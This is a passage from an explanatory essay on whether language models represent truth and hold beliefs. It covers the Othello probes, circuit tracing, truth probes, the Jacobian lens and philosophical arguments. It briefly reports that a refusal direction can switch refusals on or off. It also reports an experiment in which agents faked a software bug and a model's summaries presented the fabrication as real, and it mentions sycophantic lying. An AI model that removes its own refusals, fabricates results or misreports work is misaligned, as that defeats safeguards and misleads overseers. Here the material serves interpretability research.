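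Networks learn arrangements like this in training, without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important features, as in the example with three, and finds that the network may still leave some out, depending on the data and the number of dimensions.

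These are toy networks with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". If large models do store information in this way, a fact such as "lamp: no refund" would be spread across thousands of numbers that also carry other information, rather than stored in an entry of its own. Researchers who want to find it need tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations.

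### The Othello experiments

So far this shows only that internal structure is possible. To find out whether training on prediction creates any, researchers need a case in which they know exactly what the network should keep track of. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation usually require that an internal state reliably carry information about something and that the system use that information. Researchers can test for the information with a probe and for its use by intervening on the activations.

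In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello. Players of this board game take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the whole board. The training games consisted of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares, and the transformer never received the rules or a picture of the board.

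The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still predicted an illegal move just 0.02 per cent of the time.

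*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy for the next step. Suppose someone who has only heard the moves of your board game starts calling out legal moves, and you discover two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would suspect the listener was using the seeds to follow the game. You could test this by moving a seed and seeing whether the next call changed.

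Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network, predicting from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes on the same layer of an untrained network. They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that the intervention also worked for positions that ordinary play can't produce.

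These probes were themselves small neural networks, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a probe might have worked out the board on its own. Simple linear probes, which look only for directions, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, after which linear probes read the board accurately. The first labels had hidden the simple pattern because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. Pushing the activations along these directions was enough to change the predicted moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which the researchers made the network treat an empty square as occupied.

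Later work partly supports this result and partly complicates it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and also found evidence of an internal board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the original network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Millière and Buckner cite research suggesting that it does so with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. This sounds like Block's bag of tricks, except that these rules keep an internal board up to date. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models trained on Othello make legal moves nearly all the time but do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

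The experiments refute the argument that a network trained only to predict the next token can contain only statistics about which tokens follow which. They show much less about chatbots, because Othello, unlike the behaviour of a shop's customers, follows a few exact rules. They also don't establish understanding. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the experiments as evidence that language models build models of the world, and connected this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* accepts that the network has a representation of the board but argues that calling it a "world model" doesn't close the gap between prediction and understanding.

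### Planning a rhyme

The best-known result for a commercial chatbot came in 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used a method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from features that people can more easily interpret. For a given prompt, they then graphed how these features contributed to later features and to the output. Because the substitute is an approximation, they checked the main links by intervening on the original model.

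In one of their tests, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had produced any of the second line, a feature for the word "rabbit" was active, and the model then ended the line with that word. A system that picked each word only for its fit with the last few might have written most of the line before it needed a rhyme, and then had to find one that made sense. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they put in a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as a goal state that the model represents in advance and uses to shape the words in between.

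The model still computed f and produced one token at a time, so the next-word description was true throughout. But the probability of an early word in the line depended on an internal state about the line's last word. The interventions make this convincing, since a probe alone might have detected "rabbit" merely because the first line made that word likely.

Some newer findings lack this support. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes work by Dong and colleagues, who found that activations at the prompt carry information about general attributes of the whole upcoming response. That is suggestive, but a reader can often predict a good deal about the response from the prompt alone, for example that a request for a haiku will probably get a short answer.

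Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to allow for this. He compares a probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple parts of the input already predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. What matters is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but this did not show that the network represented the property less well. The ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the distance between floor and ceiling, the probe's score rose slightly, from 78 to 82 per cent. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent. The Othello result held up, especially with the "mine" and "yours" labels, but the input text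 largely explained some of the others. His measure tests only whether information is present, so it cannot show whether a model uses what a probe finds.

### Directions are a simplified picture too

People could easily replace the picture of a chatbot as autocomplete with a picture of it as a space in which every concept has a direction. Some results fit this second picture very well. Levine cites work on several public chat models in which a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Researchers can turn refusal on or off by adding or subtracting that direction.

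The network that adds by rotation fits less well because it places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle. No single direction can order them from smallest to largest, since 112 sits next to 0. Describing a number's position requires at least two directions and the shape that the numbers form between them. The Othello board seemed to have no simple directions until someone thought of better labels. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. They also note that networks can store and retrieve information non-linearly, although they suspect that this is usually inefficient.

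Researchers also disagree about the sparse autoencoder, the main tool for finding directions when nobody knows in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. People can often interpret these directions more easily than individual units, but Levine asks whether they are the features the network really uses or just a convenient new set of coordinates. Mathematicians have proved that methods of this kind can recover the true directions, but only if features occur in well-spread combinations. In real text, features tend to occur together, and the autoencoder may then merge them. If "refund" and "sale item" usually appeared in the same passages, it might find one direction for both and hide the distinction that the lamp case depends on.

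Even the best methods cover only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only some of the computation. If they traced the shop's chatbot and found no state for "no refund", that would be weak evidence that it had none, because the method could have missed it. If they found such a state, and altering it changed the answer in the expected way, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot had one, even if they could explain little else about the network.

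## Internal states that carry information about truth

The Othello probes worked because the researchers knew exactly what to look for. Someone who suspects the shop's chatbot of lying needs evidence of a more general state inside the network, one that differs between true and false sentences on any topic. Researchers look for such a state with a truth probe, which estimates whether a sentence is true from the activations it produces in the network.

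### How to build a truth probe

The first step is to collect undisputed true sentences and an equal number of false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and set aside 478 for testing.

The researchers then run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the full stop. Attention looks only backwards, so the full stop is the first point at which the network can have processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Poulis and colleagues studied most closely, each of the 32 layers gives a list h of 4,096 numbers. The probe turns this list into a probability:

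p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 adjustable numbers, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h, and b is an adjustable constant. The function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The direction of w is the truth direction.

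Suppose that a layer had only two numbers and that four training sentences gave these activations:

| Sentence | h | Score w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rome is in Italy (true) | (4, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Rome is in France (false) | (2, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |

Neither number alone separates the true sentences from the false ones, because the first is 2 for one of each and the second is 1 for one of each. The true sentences average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 0), so the averages differ by (2, 2), which points along (1, 1). With w = (1, 1) and b = −3, the boundary runs halfway between the two groups, and the probe classifies all four sentences correctly.

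Researchers then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on. If "Madrid is in Spain" has activations (3, 1.5), its score is 1.5 and p is 0.82. A harder test uses another topic, such as chemical elements, in case the probe has learned a pattern that only holds for cities. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for random guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one.

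The last step is an intervention, which replaces h with h + αw. With α = 2, "Paris is in Italy" moves from (0, 1) to (2, 3), the same point as "Paris is in France". The probe's output necessarily rises from 0.12 to 0.88, so the real test is how the later layers respond to the altered activations. If the model answered "no" before the change when asked whether the sentence is correct, and answers "yes" after it, the network uses whatever lies along w.

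### The first truth probes

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which answers were right. They turned each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and trained the probe to minimise

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. A probe could manage that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is near zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

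Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led the models to answer wrongly. But the formula does not include truth, so any property that exactly one text in each pair has will give a low loss. One such property is containing the word "Yes", which Burns and colleagues had to remove by standardising the two groups of activations separately. Another is being the answer that some particular author would give, and the loss does not favour the true answer over that author's answer.

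In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's internal states. They trained it on labelled sentences about several topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a topic they had left out. It was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the language model. The title claims more than this result supports, because in the main tests the researchers supplied the sentences and the language model only processed them, so it made no assertion that could have been a lie.

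Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that simple true and false sentences form two separate clusters in the activations of Llama 2 models, and that a direction learned on one topic often works on others. One of their methods finds this direction by taking the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, as in the two-dimensional example. Shifting activations along the direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true statements as false, which is causal evidence that Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy figures could not provide.

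In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) questioned whether probes like Azaria and Mitchell's detect truth. They took probes trained on sentences without "not" and tested them on negated versions, and the probes failed to generalise. A probe that labels "Paris is in France" as true but cannot reliably label "Paris is not in France" as false has probably learned something other than truth.

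### Why a probe can get negation backwards

Poulis and colleagues repeated this test at every layer. Their probe for simple city sentences was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. When they applied it to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. A useless probe would score about 0.5, so a score near 0 means the probe was still separating true sentences from false ones very well, but with the labels reversed.

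Bürger and colleagues (2024) had proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They split the information about truth into two parts. Write τ = 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s = 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activations,

h = τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P.

The general direction t_G separates true from false in every sentence. The polarity-dependent direction t_P does so too, but flips when the sentence contains "not". Suppose that t_G is (g, 0) and t_P is (0, q). A true affirmative sentence then lies at (g, q) and a false one at (−g, −q), so a probe that learns only from affirmative sentences has w = (g, q). A true negated sentence lies at (g, −q), and its score is g² − q². What happens to it depends on which part is stronger:

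| Strengths (invented) | Score of a true affirmative sentence | Score of a true negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1, q = 2 | 5 | −3 |
| g = 1, q = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| g = 2, q = 1 | 5 | 3 |

The layers of real models follow roughly this sequence. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, and the probe handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers have not yet computed whether the sentence is true, and that the two-part picture describes a stage in the processing rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

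*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes the idea that probes cannot handle negation. It hypothesises that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and compares Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper's probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to general-knowledge quizzes. The probes came from layer 12 or later, so the good results don't rule out a reversal in early layers. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore holds against particular probes, but no longer shows that networks lack a state that handles negation correctly.

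### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Even a probe that works on negated sentences may not detect anything like a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions an internal state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should usually be right about matters the model has had a chance to learn. It is for simple facts about cities, but the results are worse for sentences whose truth has to be worked out. In one of Poulis and colleagues' tasks, a probe reached 0.82 after training on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." True and false arithmetic equations with one operation separated well at layer 25, but those with three, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, were thoroughly mixed.

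These low scores are hard to interpret. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes, and only on the last token, so they may have missed a state that was there. They also did not check whether the models could answer the questions. If a model cannot do the sum, it has no accurate belief about the result for a probe to find.

High accuracy can also be misleading, because researchers train these probes on the facts, and beliefs can be false. If a model's belief-like state represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe for that state should give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score, but training on the correct labels pushes the score down. A probe that was right even about facts the model consistently gets wrong might be computing some of the answers itself rather than reading them from the model's state. Using easy sentences reduces this problem because the model's state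 is likely to match the truth.

Coherence requires the state to be consistent with the logical relations between sentences. The probabilities of "Paris is in France" and its negation should add up to 1, and a conjunction should never be more probable than either of its parts. The middle-layer probes do well on this requirement, since a probe for single facts also works on negations and on sentences that join two facts with "and". But AUROC measures only how a probe ranks sentences, so it could be perfect on both affirmative and negated sentences even if the probabilities of a sentence and its negation added up to 1.3.

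Uniformity means that one state should carry information about truth across subjects, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained to check counts over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, little better than chance, even though a different direction could separate the true sentences about those lists from the false ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and also included sycophantic lying, in which a model outputs what the user would like to hear. Probes for one kind often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all of them together performed well. The paper concludes that models have some very general truth directions, some narrow ones, and others in between that apply to only a few kinds of truth.

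The truth direction also depends on wording. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. This counts less against uniformity than it might seem to, because the network still separated true from false sentences about cities very well. Its classifications stayed much the same, although their location in activation space changed. A lie detector that relied on a single fixed direction would be unreliable, but a person's belief does not have to occupy the same neurons on every occasion either.

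A model uses an internal state only if that state influences what the model does. Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some evidence of this influence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) studied inference from premises to hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis "This lamp from the sale cannot be returned" follows from the premise "Sale items cannot be returned". Moving a premise's activations towards "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses that the premise supported and raised the probability of hypotheses it contradicted. The researchers read those probabilities from the same direction they used to move the activations, so the result shows that one internal state affects another in a sensible way, but not that the model's text would change.

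The four conditions can also conflict. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, interventions along the narrow directions changed the models' behaviour more effectively than interventions along the general ones, so the direction that looks most like a uniform sense of truth was not the most influential. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein themselves consider the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have beliefs.

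### Truth, common opinion and what the text treats as true

Most of the sentences in these experiments are true, widely repeated and accepted by everyone who writes about the subject, or else none of these things. A probe that tracks any one of the three properties would get a high score. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences for which the properties differ:

| Sentence | True | Commonly said | Treated as true in the text |
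|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", on its own | Yes | Yes | No context |
| "Goldfish have a memory of three seconds", on its own | No | Yes | No context |
| A correct but obscure population figure for a village, on its own | Yes | No | No context |
| "Paris is in Italy", in a story where borders have moved | No | No | Yes |

A probe for common opinion would give the goldfish sentence a high score and might give the village sentence a low one. This interpretation is a serious alternative because training a network to predict text rewards it for tracking what people say, whether or not it is true. Labels can't fully rule it out because the people who write them also rely on accepted opinion.

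According to Poulis and colleagues, *Truth-value judgment in language models* shows that a premise placed before a sentence can change how a probe classifies that sentence. This could happen because the probe tracks what the text treats as true, or because it tracks what the model believes, since a reasonable person also updates their beliefs on receiving new information. The finding doesn't decide between these two readings. A better test would put the same false premise in a news report and in a fairy tale. A reader may believe the premise in the report but should not believe it in the fairy tale, even while using it to follow the plot.

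This distinction matters less for the shop's chatbot, because general knowledge couldn't reveal whether this shop refunds sale items. The chatbot has to rely on the policy in its prompt. A state that tracked only what was true according to the policy could register "no refund" correctly and guide the answer. Whether that state should be called a belief would depend partly on what happened if the prompt contained an obvious falsehood, such as a claim that the shop was on the Moon.

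Disagreement between a probe and a model's output is also limited evidence of lying. Kevin Liu and colleagues (2023), cited by Poulis and colleagues, documented three kinds of disagreement and found that probes were often better calibrated when the model's output was uncertain. Of the statements to which a well-calibrated probe assigns a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent are true. If the probe handles uncertainty better than the output does, a disagreement need not mean that the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

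### Reading off the words a model could say

A truth probe can assess only the sentences that researchers give it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method for showing which concepts are active without choosing them in advance. The method looks for "verbalizable" representations, which the model could put into words if the occasion arose.

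The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at a given layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

J_ℓ is a table of numbers that translates activations at layer ℓ into their average effect on the final layer. Combining it with the step that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the tokens that the current activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. It uses an average because the aim is to find what the model could say in many contexts, not only what it is about to say in this one.

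One prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained that word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence that a model uses an internal state than most truth probes offer, because the altered state feeds into a further inference and the output changes to match.

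These representations make up a small part of the activations. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of the concept into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. The researchers then tried to replace the model's choice with another. When they swapped the first part, the new word appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

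Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language post about the research, compares this with the difference between planning where to go shopping, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they do without noticing. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

Belief is harder to define when a model's reports don't match its other behaviour. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. We would be puzzled by a person who sincerely claimed that a text was French while continuing it in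 Spanish. We might say that they had a false belief about the language and a skill that did not depend on it. For a network, it seems better to ask which state guides which behaviour than to insist that one belief guides all of it.

In another experiment, on honesty, the researchers fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 on unfinished tasks that they had interrupted to ask the model to reflect. They trained it only on the reflections, which drew on written ethical principles. They then had it summarise, without any interruption, an agent's progress in 27 transcripts. In each, the agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. Another model graded the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

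After this training, the lens showed words such as "honestly" and "truth" more often, before the model had written any of its summary. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score again, to 0.22, in the trained model but had no effect on the original model. So these states helped produce the honest summaries. But a model can represent "honestly" without representing that a particular claim is false. The experiment identifies something like a prompt towards candour, but does not show what the model represented about the bug.

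### From concepts to propositions

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method yields words without the structure that connects them. In the shop, a readout of "lamp", "refund" and "no" could mean "There is no refund on this lamp", which conflicts with the chatbot's answer, or "The customer has no lamp and wants a refund", which doesn't. The method also works poorly for ideas that take more than one token to express, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

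The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look for more than concepts in AI systems. A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, such as that the lamp is refundable. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or thinking it 70 per cent likely. Questions about lying involve both the proposition and the attitude. A system that represents "the lamp is refundable" as something the customer hopes for is in a different state from one that represents it as a fact.

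Chalmers calls the central task thought logging, which means building a tool that records an AI system's relevant attitudes as they change. For the shop's chatbot, an ideal log might contain "believes: the lamp was in the sale", "believes: sale items cannot be returned" and "aims: to please the customer". He assesses several current methods against this goal. Truth probes deal with whole propositions, but someone has to choose the propositions first. Sparse autoencoders do not need propositions chosen in advance, but they mainly find concepts. A written reasoning trace contains sentences, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

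A truth probe cannot by itself show whether a model believes a statement. If its scores for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" differ, the difference might reflect belief, or a guess about what a typical author would accept. To tell which, one would have to examine the effects of the internal state. For example, if a model believes that a lamp is not refundable and wants to save the customer a wasted journey, that belief should lead it to warn the customer. A record of what the refund policy's author thinks need not have that effect.

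### From representation to belief

This is why Goldstein and Levinstein treat internal representation and dispositions to act as separate questions. They are fairly confident about representation. They draw five conditions for it from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet each to some degree. The Othello experiments tested the first two, that internal states carry information and that the system uses it. The third is that the system uses its representations in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and one of their examples is the network that adds by rotation.

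Goldstein and Levinstein's fourth condition is that the structure of representations should match the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. They cite a study in which GPT-3 was given examples matching the names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes, and could then match the names of blue ones to the right codes. Their fifth condition is that some process must have selected the states for the job they do. Training does this much as evolution does, by keeping changes to the weights that reduce the loss. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of these conditions to a degree, but think language models satisfy them far better.

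They find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. On the accounts they discuss, a belief leads to action only when combined with a desire or something like one. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella because they want to stay dry. The most suggestive evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting to fix it, but the goal comes from the user's instructions, and current agents usually begin each session without memory of earlier ones.

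Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in a question can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to credit the system with one set of beliefs. They suggest two replies that defenders of machine belief could develop. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give varying answers because it doesn't always say what it believes. On this second view, inconsistency would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

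The second reply needs evidence from the network's internal states. Without it, almost any unreliable system could count as a liar with a secret and consistent opinion. If the shop's chatbot promised refunds to polite customers and refused them to rude ones, while an internal state represented "no refund" throughout and influenced its other outputs, the reply would be quite convincing. If that state changed along with the answers, the chatbot would have no stable opinion for its answers to contradict. Truth probes could help distinguish these cases, but only if researchers found the right direction again for each wording of the question.

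The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a believer must be able to give up a belief given strong evidence against it. Since a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, one might conclude that it can't believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the activations change as new text arrives, and that models can learn from examples within a conversation. They compare the weights to standing beliefs, like Kai's forgotten fact about snails, and the activations to beliefs that are active at a given moment. If an employee pastes a corrected refund policy into the chat, the chatbot may revise its state about the lamp for the rest of that conversation, but the next customer's conversation will start without the correction.

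## The argument from next-word prediction to having no beliefs

It is a short step from the next-word picture to the verdict that a chatbot has no view about the lamp, and so nothing to be honest or dishonest about. Written out, the argument is:

1. A chatbot only predicts words.
2. A system that only predicts words has no beliefs.
3. So a chatbot has no beliefs.
4. A sincere statement expresses what the speaker believes, and a lie contradicts it.
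5. So a chatbot can neither be sincere nor lie.

Deflationists hold that ascribing mental states to language models is always a mistake, and they accept the conclusion that chatbots have no beliefs. Inflationists hold that at least some of these ascriptions are warranted.

The claim about sincerity and lying is fairly safe. Carson and Shiffrin would say that a speaker can lie without believing the opposite, but they have in mind speakers who have many other beliefs. The main problem is that "only" is ambiguous. It may mean that the chatbot's whole output consists of tokens drawn from predicted probabilities. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at the probabilities or why such a system could not have beliefs. Or "only" may mean that the network contains nothing except statistics about which words follow which. That would explain why it had no beliefs, but the Othello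 and rhyming experiments are evidence against this description of the network. The argument looks convincing if "only" changes its meaning between the first line and the second.

The best-known defences of the conclusion avoid this slip by naming something that prediction leaves out.

### Form without meaning

For the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, what prediction leaves out is the link between words and anything else. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation between forms and what speakers use them to get across:

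M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. One pair in M joins the words "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish that the hearer open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Hearers do this with the help of the expression's standard meaning in English, what they know of the situation and their guesses about the speaker. A model that learns from text alone receives the expressions without the intents or the standard meanings, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text could teach it the relation.

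They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A. She asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. It had seemed to understand her only because she supplied the meaning of its replies.

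On this account, the compliment about the catapult was neither sincere nor a lie, because the octopus had no opinion of the catapult and did not know it was paying a compliment. But the octopus in the story does have a mind, which a language model might not. The octopus is lonely and pretends to be B, so it deceives A about who is writing, even though it can't lie to her about coconuts.

Bender and Koller considered the reply that a network's internal representations are a kind of meaning. They granted that these representations capture some things, such as which words are similar, but called this a weak reflection of meaning that would not help anyone build a catapult. The Othello network later recovered a whole board from lists of moves. Bender and Koller could answer that the board follows from the moves, so the network found a pattern within the form, and that nothing connected this pattern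 to a wooden board with discs on it. That seems fair, though it means accepting that form can contain a great deal.

Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus must eventually fail is harder to defend. They argued that because people keep finding new things to talk about, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a machine that adds by carrying digits can do sums it hasn't memorised. They also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an early language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots would do far better, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because their training text includes a lot of advice about bears.

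The argument also covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text, a narrower group than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning if its training included photographs, records of interaction or even labels saying that one sentence follows from another. They also accept that a collection of computer programs may contain tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, which a suitably equipped learner could use. Commercial chatbots have learned from people's rankings of their replies, and many also process images, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands.

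### What a bare model does

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London distinguishes the bare model, a function from tokens to probabilities, from the larger system that users talk to. In his account, someone who gives the bare model "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. The model uses the same operation to complete "Twinkle twinkle" and a sentence about Frodo returning to the Shire, and nothing in that operation distinguishes the answer about the Moon as the only one that states a fact about the real world.

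His main example is the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "Burundi" is likely to follow those words without knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about twinkling. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi but doesn't believe it.

Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that a simple chatbot still has none, because having a belief about the world requires being able to revise it in light of evidence from the world. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask a friend or argue the point, while a simple chatbot has no such way to test what it says.

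He also claimed that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be, could not in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Work on truth probes gives reason to doubt this. Since a probe for one kind of truth often works poorly on another, the network may not process sentences about the Moon and the Shire in quite the same way. But part of his argument still holds, because the network learned any such difference from text, and a bare model cannot check whether the text was wrong.

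van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, answer him with a similar prompt, "The capital city of the Netherlands is". They accept that the training objective is simple, but point out that networks learn to represent how the phrases in a sentence fit together and how the things it mentions are related, although nobody trains them to do so. The connection between "the capital city" and "of the Netherlands" is one clue to "Amsterdam". They add that none of this requires the model really to understand anything, so their reply counts against the idea of mere word statistics and leaves the point about evidence alone.

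Readers often took Shanahan to mean that a next-token predictor can't have beliefs. He rejects that reading in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), explaining that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate and that he wishes he had put some sentences more carefully. The word fits someone who is asked whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks inside and reports back. A chatbot that can only exchange text is far from that case, but using the word requires less caution as designers let the chatbot process images, retrieve web pages, run programs or control a robot. By this standard, the word suits a shop's chatbot that can open the current refund policy and the customer's order better than one that relies only on its weights.

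### When the character makes the assertion

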